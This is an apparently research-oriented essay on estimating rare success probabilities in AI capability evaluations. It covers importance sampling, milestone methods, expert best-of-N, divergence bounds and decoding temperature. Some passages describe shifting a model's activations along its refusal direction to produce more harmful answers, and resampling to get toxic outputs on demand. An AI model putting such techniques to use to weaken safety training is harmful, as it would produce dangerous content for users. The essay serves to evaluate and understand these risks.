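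Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any finite number of runs and any way of grouping the unfinished ones. This is a stronger guarantee than importance sampling has, since importance sampling is biased when its proposal can never produce some of the successful runs. The estimate applies only to the prompt used in the runs, because a different prompt would give every token a different distribution.

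Liu and colleagues' experiments also show that an unbiased method can give a poor estimate in a single run. In one experiment, the prompt began a story about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. More than a million ordinary samples put its probability at 1.24 × 10^-5. With a budget of 14,336 samples, a version of the method that grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activations averaged 1.25 × 10^-5 over 40 repetitions, but the spread between repetitions was about 2 × 10^-5, larger than the average. A version that grouped the stories at random was also unbiased, but it returned zero in 91% of repetitions.

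### When a successful proposal refutes an inability claim

Importance sampling works well only if the evaluator has found a proposal distribution under which the model often succeeds. A critic can then argue that, by finding it, the evaluator has already refuted the claim that the model cannot do the task.

The argument is sound if the proposal's setup, s₁, belongs to S, the class of setups that a capable user might plausibly try. In the five-choice task p(s₁) is 1/32, so if s₁ is in S, the maximum of p over S is at least 1/32 and the inability claim is false, whatever the value of p(s₀). If s₁ is outside S, its success does not affect the claim.

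Whether a user could produce s₁ depends partly on access. A user who can reach the model only through a company's web page can't alter the weights as an evaluator can, but if the weights are public, almost anyone with the right equipment can. Weights can also become public later, through a release or a theft, and a claim that relies on restricted access then no longer holds.

A proposal's success can also depend on what the evaluator knew when building it. Suppose the evaluator looks up the five correct actions and adds a bonus to the model's score for each one, so that the agent picks it half the time. This proposal also succeeds in 1 run in 32 and gives a good estimate of 10^-10. But with the same bonus, a program that picks tokens at random would get through the network just as often. The success comes from the evaluator's knowledge of the answer, and a user who already has the answer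 doesn't need the model. A prompt that tells the agent to list its options and check them against the map is different, because whoever wrote it needn't know which actions are right.

I'll say that a change "unlocks" an ability if it would also raise success on versions of the task whose answers its designer never saw, and "supplies" the ability if it wouldn't. The checking prompt should raise success on a network with a different layout, but the bonus wouldn't, because it rewards five particular actions.

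Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built proposals that come close to pure unlocking. They wanted to estimate the probability that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a given request, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Their proposal is an "unsafe" version of the same model, made by finding the direction in its internal activations associated with refusing and shifting the activations so that the model refuses less often. They chose the strength of the shift and two other settings on 10% of the requests, then used the resulting proposal for all of them. For the other 90%, the proposal can't contain an answer tailored to the request, so what the unsafe version writes must come from what the model had already learned.

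The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they describe the unmodified model. An evaluator could truthfully report that the model gives a harmful answer to a particular request once in 10,000 tries while also having a modified version that gives one far more often. Anyone with the weights can make the same modification, and the weights of all five models in the study are public. However, an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and a high score from the judge doesn't establish that the instructions would work.

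A single proposal can unlock one part of a task and supply another. Yang and colleagues discuss an event in which an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. They suggest a search signal that rewards only the delete command, since the event can't happen without it. Training this way would give the proposal the command, but the proposal would have to obtain the permissions by itself. Its success would refute a claim that the model can't obtain permissions, but wouldn't show whether the model would have thought of the command.

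Training can also find an answer that nobody supplied. If a script checks whether a run reached the final machine, an evaluator can train the agent on the script's output without knowing any of the correct actions. The trained weights will then contain the solution, and the agent would fail on a new layout. By the test above, this counts as supplying the answer, yet a user with the same script and enough computing power could run the same training. In such a case, users may be able to get a success that the original model could not produce, and an inability claim about S depends on what users can do.

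The Weighted Ensemble method does not alter the model, but its copying procedure is a kind of scaffold. In the version of the cabinet story where the estimates averaged 1.25 × 10^-5, or about one toxic story per 80,000 ordinary samples, 54% of the final samples were toxic. A user who can run the model from any half-finished text and has a classifier to rank the results can use the same procedure to get toxic stories on demand. In the five-choice task, a user who can save the network's state after each correct pick needs about 100 tries per choice, or 500 in all.

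### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues' 2024 evaluation included a method, expert best-of-N, that is hard to classify as unlocking or supplying. At each step the model writes N possible next actions. The evaluators sort them by the probability the model gave them, and a human expert goes down the list and takes the first one that looks like progress. The model writes every action, which suggests unlocking, but the expert may supply the solution by choosing among them.

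The expert's contribution depends on the number of possible actions. Suppose each point in the five-choice task offers 100 actions and the expert knows the network. With 16 samples per point, a correct action is sampled about 15% of the time, and the agent completes all five points in about 7 runs out of 100,000. With 500 samples per point, it completes them in about 97% of runs. But a program choosing at random among the 100 actions would do exactly as well, so we can't learn anything about the model from this result.

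Now suppose that a step calls for a working 200-line program. Random generation would practically never produce one, even in 500 billion samples. If the model produces one within 500 samples, most of the information came from the model, because the expert's choice among 500 options adds at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, and specifying the program takes thousands. The expert's help matters little at such a step, unless it accumulates over many of them. A user who can run each program and see whether it works can make the same choice without an expert, in which case the assisted agent belongs to S.

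Phuong and colleagues tried to account for the expert's help. If the expert takes the action in position i on the list, their method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and the estimated success probability is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. Højmark and colleagues point out that this looks like importance sampling with the wrong weights. The expert-assisted agent is the proposal distribution, so the correct factor at each step is the probability of the action under the unassisted model divided by its probability under the assisted one. That ratio is close to 1 at a step where nearly everything the model writes would make progress, but the method's factor is never higher than 1/2, even if the expert takes the first action on the list.

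Adding trivial steps to a task therefore lowers the estimate without making the task harder. If the agent also has to print "hello world" at the end, the estimate halves. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can convert the method's bits into a success rate, because an easy task with enough trivial steps would have the same number of bits as a hard one.

They tested the method on the ten agent tasks mentioned earlier, with three runs per task and 16 samples per step. In one task, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight submissions. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. Eight factors of 1/2 multiply to 1/256, or 0.4%, so the method could hardly have given a higher estimate for a task with eight steps. The estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the actual success rates.

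### Milestones and the probability of a narrower event

The milestone method, which multiplies the success rates of successive subtasks, estimates the probability of completing every milestone in the prescribed order. Runs that reach the goal in some other way are successes too, and the product leaves them out. So, apart from sampling error and any effect of the starting states,

P(success along the prescribed path) ≤ p(s₀) ≤ max over s in S of p(s).

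An evaluator who quotes a milestone estimate as an upper limit on what the model can do makes two mistakes, one about the event (the first inequality) and one about the setup (the second inequality).

Højmark and colleagues separated the first of these by grading the same agents in two ways. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times, and ran each milestone 100 times starting from the agent's own earlier successes. When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate's interval missed the measured success rate on seven of ten tasks. It missed on only one under the stricter grading, which counted a full run only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in order. All the figures below come from their data.

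| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit of interval) | Every milestone correct, in order | Final answer correct | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Deduce who gave no gift | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Work out quantities of freon | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
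| Repeated doubling | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The count of seven is a little uncertain because the "true" rates are themselves measured from 100 runs. On one of the seven tasks, the measured rate was 76% and the interval ended at 75.3%. The one miss under strict grading rests on a single success in 100 runs. But the gaps on the folder puzzles and the freon task are far too wide to be chance. Højmark and colleagues also chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, which should favour the method, and they expect larger gaps on work such as debugging a big program, where there are several sensible places to start.

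Milestones greatly reduce sampling error, and Højmark and colleagues prove that the variance is never higher than with direct sampling. In the five-choice task, 10,000 tries at each point would estimate the 10^-10 success probability to within about 22%, while direct sampling would need about 200 billion full runs for the same precision. But if the agent also finds a saved password in one run out of a million and goes straight to the final machine, its success probability is about 10^-6, while the milestone estimate is still 10^-10 with a 22% error bar. More samples wouldn't correct the estimate, because it only covers the prescribed path.

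### What the interval covers

A confidence interval accounts only for the error from sampling one distribution. It does so reliably only if the observed weights are typical, and the example of the second route shows that they may not be.

Changes of setup, which the interval does not cover, can matter far more. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that an estimate for one request is a poor guide to a model's behavior in deployment. An error bar of 18%, or even a factor of 15, is narrow next to such a shift, and drawing more samples with the original wording would not widen it to cover other wordings.

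Zero probabilities void the guarantee, and their effect depends on which distribution contains them. If the proposal gives zero probability to a run that the reference setup could produce, the estimator never samples that run and is biased downwards. Angell and colleagues prevent this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal at every token, so that anything the original model could write remains possible.

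The same trouble arises when an evaluator widens the definition of the event and reuses old samples. Liu and colleagues show that the ideal proposal for the old event gives zero probability to everything the new definition adds. In their test on the rhinoceros story, they tuned two proposal-based methods for a toxicity threshold of 5 and reused the samples at a threshold of 3, which gave estimates about 60% too low. Weighted Ensemble estimates based on the model's activations stayed within about 2%, because those samples came from the original model and did not depend on the event's definition in the same way.

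If the reference distribution P gives every successful run zero probability, the estimator correctly returns zero. Suppose the scaffold's tool has no command for the third correct action in the five-choice task, so p is exactly 0. A proposal with a fuller tool might succeed in 1 run out of 32, but each success would have a weight of zero, and the estimate would be zero every time, with no sampling error. If someone later adds the missing command, p becomes 10^-10 with the first prompt and about 3% with the second. Neither figure could have been estimated from samples of the old setup, however many were drawn. Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens, such as top-p, can also give successful runs zero probability.

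## How far a tiny probability can move when the distribution changes a little

An evaluator can use importance weights to carry an estimate from one setup to another only if they can compute the second setup's probabilities. An inability claim also covers setups that nobody has run. For those, an evaluator might argue that if the success probability is 10^-10 in one setup, it must also be tiny in another that differs only slightly. Whether this argument works depends on how the evaluator measures the difference.

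P and p mean the same as before, but Q is now the distribution of any other setup and q is its success probability. The likelihood ratio L(y) = Q(y)/P(y), the inverse of the importance weight, is how many times as likely a run y is under Q as under P.

Without an assumption about the new distribution Q, the original success probability p puts no limit on the new one, q. For any q between 0 and 1, multiplying the probability of every successful run by q/p and that of every failed run by (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives a distribution with success probability q. The new probabilities still add up to 1, and no impossible run becomes possible. If p is 10^-10, for example, raising it to 0.9 makes each successful run nine billion times as likely and each failed run about a tenth as likely.

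### A cap on every run

The simplest assumption is that no run becomes more than M times as likely. Adding up over the successful runs gives

q = Σ Q(y) ≤ M × Σ P(y) = M p.

This bound is proportional to p, so if p is ten million times smaller, the bound is too. In the five-choice task, the prompt that tells the agent to check its options makes each correct pick 50 times as likely, so a successful run becomes 50^5, or 312.5 million, times as likely. Multiplying this by the original success probability of 10^-10 gives 1/32, which is exactly the success probability under that prompt.

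The bound is hard to use because M has to cover every run, including runs that nobody has seen. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) mentions it only as a crude and trivial bound. M also grows quickly with the length of the run. *Anchored Decoding*, which proposes a method for reducing copyright risk from language models, includes an option that limits each token's probability to a fixed multiple of its probability under a second model. If that multiple is 1.01, a run of 10,000 tokens can become 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43, times as likely. For p = 10^-10 and a run of that length, the bound exceeds 1, and so excludes nothing, once the multiple passes about 1.0023.

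*Anchored Decoding* (2026) itself relies mainly on a looser limit, the KL divergence, and describes a worst-case cap as overly restrictive for its purpose.

### A limit on the average change

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over runs drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln L(y).

Suppose we know that this divergence is at most r nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It then takes a few steps to derive the largest q that this limit allows.

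Sort the runs into successes and failures and forget everything else about them. Discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence, a result known as the data-processing inequality, so KL(Q‖P) is at least the divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability q and the other with probability p. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this inequality to put a minimum price on training a language model to solve a mathematical problem more often. The price is

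k(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A distribution attains this minimum if it scales the probabilities of all successful runs by one factor and those of all failed runs by another, as in the construction above. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) derives a worst case of the same form for a broad family of divergences. The function k(q) is zero at q = p and rises steadily to ln(1/p) at q = 1, as *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes for the same equation. So if r is below ln(1/p), exactly one q above p solves k(q) = r, and that q is the worst case. If r is larger, q can be 1.

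Solving the equation numerically gives these worst cases:

| Reference probability p | KL limit 0.01 nats | KL limit 0.1 nats | KL limit 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% |
| 10^-6 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 10^-10 | 0.068% | 0.59% | 5.2% |

If the distribution can shift by at most one nat, making the estimated probability ten million times smaller lowers the worst-case probability only about fourfold. Even with a limit of 0.01 nats, an event with an estimated probability of 10^-10 could happen up to about once in 1,500 runs.

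The success probability can rise this much because the KL divergence needed to guarantee success grows only logarithmically as p shrinks. Conditioning the reference distribution on success gives a distribution that always succeeds, which is also the best possible proposal for importance sampling. It makes each successful run 1/p times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference is exactly ln(1/p), or 23 nats for p = 10^-10. A setup that behaves like this always-successful agent in a fraction f of runs and like the reference agent in the rest has a divergence of at most f × 23 nats. One nat therefore allows f = 1/23, or 4.3%, which is most of the 5.2% in the table. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) shows that the worst-case probability within r nats approaches r/ln(1/p) as p shrinks.

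A related problem arises in the study of extreme losses. According to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025), even when the average loss is finite under the baseline distribution, it may be infinite under some distributions within a fixed KL divergence of that baseline.

### Limits that take large ratios seriously

The distribution that reaches 5.2% makes each successful run about 520 million times as likely. The KL divergence registers that factor only through its logarithm, about 20, and weights it by the 5.2% of runs that succeed, which comes to about one nat. A measure that averaged a power of the ratio would register the change much more strongly. The Rényi divergences do this. For an order α greater than 1,

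D_α(Q‖P) = ln(average of L^α over runs from P) / (α − 1).

This quantity never decreases as α grows. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and ln M, the logarithm of the largest ratio, as α goes to infinity.

A bound on q follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product. For non-negative X and Y,

average of XY ≤ (average of X^α)^(1/α) × (average of Y^β)^(1/β), with β = α/(α − 1).

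Take averages over runs from P, let X be the likelihood ratio L, and let Y be the success indicator Φ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of LΦ is q. Any power of Φ equals Φ, so the average of Y^β is p. Substituting the definition of D_α gives

q ≤ (p × e^(D_α))^((α − 1)/α).

At order 2, the bound is q ≤ √(p × average of L²). With p = 10^-10 and a limit of one nat, the bound is 1.6 × 10^-5 at order 2 and 2.5 × 10^-9 at order 10, compared with 5.2% under a KL limit of one nat. Cutting p from 10^-3 to 10^-10 lowers the order-2 bound by a factor of about 3,200. But a limit of one nat at order 2 is a stricter assumption than a KL limit of one nat. The distribution that reaches 5.2% has a KL divergence of one nat but an order-2 divergence of about 17 nats.

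*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) proves a general version of this inequality, with a matching lower bound on the new probability. The paper notes that the usual bounds based on KL divergence are not useful for rare events, where relative error matters more than absolute error. One of its examples is the probability that a standard Brownian motion, a randomly wandering path, rises above 4 within one unit of time, which is about 6.33 × 10^-5. The paper then allows an unknown drift of at most 0.1 in either direction, which corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats. With the best choice of α, about 44, the formula bounds the new probability by about 9.8 × 10^-5. The exact value for a constant upward drift of 0.1 is 9.4 × 10^-5, slightly below the bound. If the only constraint were a KL divergence of at most 0.005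 nats, the probability could reach 0.2%, about 20 times the bound.

Dupuis and colleagues (2019) optimise the bound over all orders and show that the upper bound on q is 1, and therefore uninformative, if the KL divergence of Q from P exceeds ln(1/p). They also bound how fast a rare event's probability changes as a parameter of the model varies. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an event of probability 10^-10, a standard bound of the Cramér–Rao type allows the logarithm of the probability to change at a rate of up to 100,000 per unit shift in the mean. Dupuis and colleagues' bound is about 7 for any event of that probability, so shifting the mean by 0.01 changes the probability by at most about 7%. A small change in the distribution therefore doesn't always change a tiny probability much. Here, knowing that only the mean shifts rules out the worst cases in the table.

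*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) compares KL and Rényi bounds. In its comparisons, the KL bound is tighter for common events, but the Rényi bound is tighter once events are rare enough, and the paper suggests computing both and using the smaller. It explains that a KL bound uses only the mean of the log-likelihood ratio, whereas a bound for rare events must control all its moments, including the effect of very large ratios.

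In their main application, Birrell and colleagues fitted a model to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries and computed the average of one divided by the lifetime, which depends heavily on early failures. The fitted model gives 0.00153. They estimated the KL divergence between the model and the data at about 0.074 nats and assumed that the true distribution might have a heavier tail near zero, of a particular mathematical form. The worst case was then 0.00194, about 27% higher. The KL bound gives no answer for this quantity. But the data contain very few early failures, so the form of the tail is a modelling choice, and the 27% depends on it.

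An evaluator of AI agents has the same problem. Suppose the checking prompt in the five-choice task changes only the chance of each correct pick. Its order-2 divergence from the reference setup is then 16.1 nats, which gives a bound of 3.14%, close to the true 3.125%. But about 99% of the average of L² comes from successful runs, which the reference agent produces once in ten billion attempts. If an evaluator estimated this average from 1,000 reference runs, usually no run would get past the second choice, and the estimate would be about 6.6 instead of 9.9 million. The estimated bound would then be about 2.6 × 10^-5, more than 1,000 times lower than the true success probability.

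### Small changes over long runs

The KL divergence between two setups is the sum, over token positions, of the divergence between their next-token distributions, averaged over the preceding texts that the new setup produces. Tool results add nothing to this sum if the environment responds the same way under both setups. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses this decomposition to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to show that limiting the divergence to δ per token still allows the total to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

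A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is small, equal to that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52.2% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to one nat, which can raise a probability of 10^-10 to as high as 5.2%. Over 10,000 tokens it adds up to ten nats, which can raise the same probability to as high as 46%.

The KL divergence from conditioning on success looks just as small when averaged over a long run. For p = 10^-10 it is 23 nats, or 0.0023 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. An agent that always succeeds can therefore be, on average, about as close to the reference agent at each token as a 53.4% coin is to a fair one. In the five-choice task, the divergence is concentrated in the tokens where the agent makes its picks. Raising the chance of a correct pick from 0.01 to 1 adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and five such picks add 23. The two agents can behave identically at all other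 tokens, so a small average per token is poor evidence that two setups have similar abilities.

Rényi bounds also weaken with length, but more slowly. Atar and colleagues analyze a queue where customers arrive at random and the probability of an overflow falls exponentially with the length of the period, at a rate of c nats per time step. If a different pattern of arrivals has a Rényi divergence of at most d per step, their bound still falls exponentially as long as d is less than c. For an agent with p = 10^-10 over 10,000 tokens, the equivalent of c is 0.0023 nats per token. Suppose the order-2 divergence is at most 0.001 nats at every token, whatever text came before. The total is then at most ten nats, and q is at most 0.15%, compared with 46% for the same total of KL divergence. This per-token limit is hard to meet because it must hold even at the few tokens where the agent makes a decisive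 choice, and the checking prompt exceeds it at every pick.

### What the worst case assumes

Each worst case comes from a distribution that raises the probability of the successful runs and of nothing else. Constructing it requires knowing which runs succeed, and an ordinary change of prompt isn't aimed at those runs. If an evaluator asks the agent to write its reasoning in French, nearly every token changes and the divergence may reach hundreds of nats, far more than the 23 at which success is certain in the worst case. The success probability might still stay the same or fall. The bound of 1 is correct in that case, but it is not a forecast. Similarly, the 5.2% in the table is an upper limit for a setup one nat away, and there may be no prompt that produces the worst-case distribution.

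Elicitation falls between an unaimed change and a perfectly aimed one, because the person doing it wants success but can only influence the model through instructions, tools or training. Under the checking prompt, for example, the agent makes 1.94 picks per run on average, and each adds 1.61 nats, so the prompt lies about 3.1 nats from the reference setup. The closest distribution with the same success probability, 1/32, is only 0.58 nats away. If all 3.1 nats had gone into raising success, the probability would have been about 15%. Most of the change instead went into runs that made one or two better picks and then failed.

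An evaluator needs evidence about how well aimed the plausible changes are before dismissing the worst case as too pessimistic. Real changes may never be perfectly aimed, but neither a small p nor a small KL divergence shows how far they fall short. The bounds rule out high success rates only when someone can justify a limit on the ratios themselves, as a company might if its software enforced a strict cap on them at every token. Even that limit fails when a new command in the agent's tools makes previously impossible runs possible, because the divergence is then infinite.

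A KL bound is also of limited practical use, because an evaluator has to run a new setup to estimate its divergence from the reference, and could count successes in those runs instead. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 failures in a row put q below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, a much tighter bound than the 5.2% that one nat allows. If nobody has run the setup, evaluators have to assume the divergence.

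## Temperature and other decoding settings

Changes to the decoding settings are an exception, because an evaluator with the weights doesn't have to assume the divergence these changes cause. The settings act on scores the model has already computed, so the evaluator can calculate how likely a recorded run would have been at any other temperature.

At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities by dividing them by the temperature T, exponentiating, and rescaling so that the total is 1:

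P_T(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The sum cancels in the ratio between two tokens, which leaves

P_T(i) / P_T(j) = e^((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T) = (P₁(i) / P₁(j))^(1/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Odds of 99 to 1 at T = 1 become 9,801 to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 10 to 1 at T = 2.

### A peak between two falls

The five-choice task has so far consisted of five picks and nothing else. A real agent also writes a lot of routine text, such as file paths and command syntax, where a single slip can ruin the run. Suppose each run also contains 2,000 routine tokens, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.9999 at T = 1, and any slip is fatal. Suppose too that at every pick and every routine token the agent has only two options, one right and one wrong. Then

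p(T) = [1 / (1 + 99^(1/T))]^5 × [1 / (1 + 9,999^(−1/T))]^2,000.

| Temperature | One pick right | All five picks right | All routine tokens right | Whole run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.1 × 10^-20 | 99.998% | 1.1 × 10^-20 |
| 1 | 1% | 10^-10 | 82% | 8.2 × 10^-11 |
| 1.35 | 3.2% | 3.4 × 10^-8 | 11% | 3.9 × 10^-9 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 6.4 × 10^-6 | 2.3 × 10^-9 | 1.4 × 10^-14 |

A higher temperature raises the chance of success at the picks, where the model favours the wrong action, but lowers it on the routine tokens, where the model favours the right one. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 makes success about seven billion times less likely, and raising it to 2 makes it nearly 6,000 times less likely. An evaluator who tried only those three values would find T = 1 best, but success is 48 times as likely at T = 1.35, which is close to the peak, as at T = 1.

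An evaluator with the logits can avoid this mistake with little extra compute. Successful runs from a rare-event estimator can be reweighted to T = 1.35, as they can to any setup with known probabilities, and one batch of runs is enough to estimate the whole curve. The estimate gets less reliable as T moves away from the temperature the sampling was designed for, because the weights of long runs become very uneven.

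The calculation depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong options, which can't be determined from the success probability alone. If each pick offered 100 equally likely actions, the right one would have probability 0.01 at every temperature, and raising T would only add slips. The two-option assumption also makes high temperatures look better than they are, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all wrong at any given point, and their combined probability grows as T rises.

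### Settings that remove tokens

Greedy decoding means decoding at temperature 0, the limit of the formula above as T approaches 0. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen cutoff, such as 0.95. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

In the five-choice task at T = 1, the wrong action has probability 0.99, so a top-p cutoff of 0.95 keeps only that action. The software discards the right action at every pick, which makes the success probability exactly zero. Without the cutoff, a successful run has probability 8.2 × 10^-11. Greedy decoding also gives zero because it always picks the wrong action.

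The same cutoff has the opposite effect at higher temperatures if the software applies temperature before the cutoff. At T = 2, the wrong action's probability falls to 91%, so the cutoff no longer excludes the right action. Routine tokens are still right 99% of the time, so the cutoff excludes all the wrong ones. The success probability is 0.0913^5, or 6.4 × 10^-6. At T = 3 it is 1.8 × 10^-4, about one run in 5,600, which is two million times the value at T = 1 without a cutoff.

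Varying one setting at a time would miss this. Changing temperature alone raises the success probability by a factor of 48. At T = 1, the best cutoff lies between 0.99 and 0.9999, where it removes the slips and keeps the right actions. It raises the success probability only from 8.2 × 10^-11 to 10^-10. The factor of two million is specific to this invented task, and the many wrong tokens in a real vocabulary would shrink it. But evaluators who test decoding settings separately have no general reason to expect the gains to multiply.

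### What experiments have found

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured such curves for real questions. They tested four models, the largest being GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. Nearly every curve had a single peak. If the greedy answer was right, the success probability started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If it was wrong, the success probability started at 0, rose to a peak at some positive temperature and then fell, as in the five-choice task.

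Orly and colleagues define a question's efficient range as the temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its best value. The range narrows slowly as questions get harder, in proportion to the logarithm of the difficulty. In the five-choice task with routine tokens, it runs from about 1.2 to 1.5, which excludes the reference temperature. With 1,500 samples per temperature, their curves give little information about success rates far below one in a thousand, so assuming a single peak at 10^-10 is an extrapolation.

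In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) make the stronger claim that a model can solve some hard questions only at particular temperatures. They drew 1,024 answers per question at each of twelve temperatures from four small Qwen3 models. Their worked example is a competition problem that Qwen3-4B solved twice at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. This example is weak evidence, because if the model were equally likely to solve the problem at both temperatures, two successes would fall at the same temperature half the time.

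The paper's headline gain, an average of 7.3 percentage points from pooling all the temperatures, compares more than 12,000 samples with 1,024. The paper also reports a fairer comparison for Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Not counting correct answers that rested on invalid reasoning, the model solved no more problems with 13,312 samples at one temperature than with 1,024. Spreading samples over many temperatures added 6.67 points, or two problems.

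Wu and colleagues also found that average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, because easy questions, which the models solve at any setting, dominate the average. This helps explain why studies that report one overall score often find little effect. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning by agents, accuracy at T = 0 and T = 1 differed by no more than 3% for any model. In the multi-turn puzzles of *Query Your Way Out* (2026), raising Qwen3's temperature from 0.2 changed its success rate from 11.7% to 10.8%, a difference of one puzzle out of 120. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak at moderate temperatures, but the counts were 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct out of 156, and these differences are well within chance.

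Larger effects appear within single models and single groups of tasks, and they don't share a direction:

- On mechanical engineering problems, Ministral-3's success rate fell from 54% to 42% as the temperature rose from 0, while a version of GPT-OSS that reasons before answering did better at higher temperatures, according to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026).
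- *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) describes the overall effect as slight, yet DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on one group of easy tasks differed by 27 percentage points between T = 0 and T = 1.
- In the agent tests of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model did best at temperatures of about 0.85 to 1.0 and another at 0.55, the lowest value tried. The second model also had top-p and top-k limits, which may have dampened the effect of temperature.
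- Across 7,150 runs of a group task with GPT-4.1 agents, the odds of success were about 50% higher at T = 1 than at T = 0, as *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports.

Temperature can also affect the success rate by changing how often outputs hit the length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B with weights compressed to two bits each. Under greedy decoding, it fell into repetitive loops in 28.8% of its outputs and hit the length limit in 26.2%. At T = 0.6, those figures were 18.0% and 13.2%, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. The accuracy gain might well have been different with another length limit.

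### Sharpening whole outputs

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution of each token separately. Another option is to sharpen the distribution over whole outputs, by raising each output's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling:

P_α(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α, summing over all outputs y′.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that sharpening the distribution over whole outputs by a power α differs from sampling at temperature 1/α. In a small example similar to the paper's, a model can give four two-token answers: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba", "bb" and "bc" with probability 0.2 each. Sharpening whole outputs with α = 2 gives "ab" a weight of 0.16 against 0.04 for each of the others, so its probability rises to 57%. At T = 0.5, the model first chooses between "a" at 0.4 and "b" at 0.6. Squaring these gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the probability of "ab"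 drops to 31%. The low temperature favours "b" because it is the likelier first token, even though every answer that starts with it is less likely than "ab".

Nobody can sample directly from the sharpened distribution, because normalizing it requires a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard way of sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. The model extends its answer by 192 tokens at a time. After each extension, the procedure picks a random position in the answer so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the rewrite at random. The acceptance probability is higher for answers that are more likely under the original model, and it includes a correction for how the rewrite was produced. Karan and Du use α = 4, rewrite at T = 0.25 and make ten rewrite attempts per extension, which takes nearly nine times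 as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The procedure uses no correct answers and no further training.

They compared it with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's procedure | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
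| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, short programs (HumanEval) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

In each row, lowering the temperature accounts for more than half of the procedure's gain over ordinary sampling. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for the rest. They found that the procedure and its successors don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and mostly keep the candidates with the highest probability under the model. A simple method that generates 16 answers in parallel and repeatedly copies the most probable unfinished ones scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for one of the successors.

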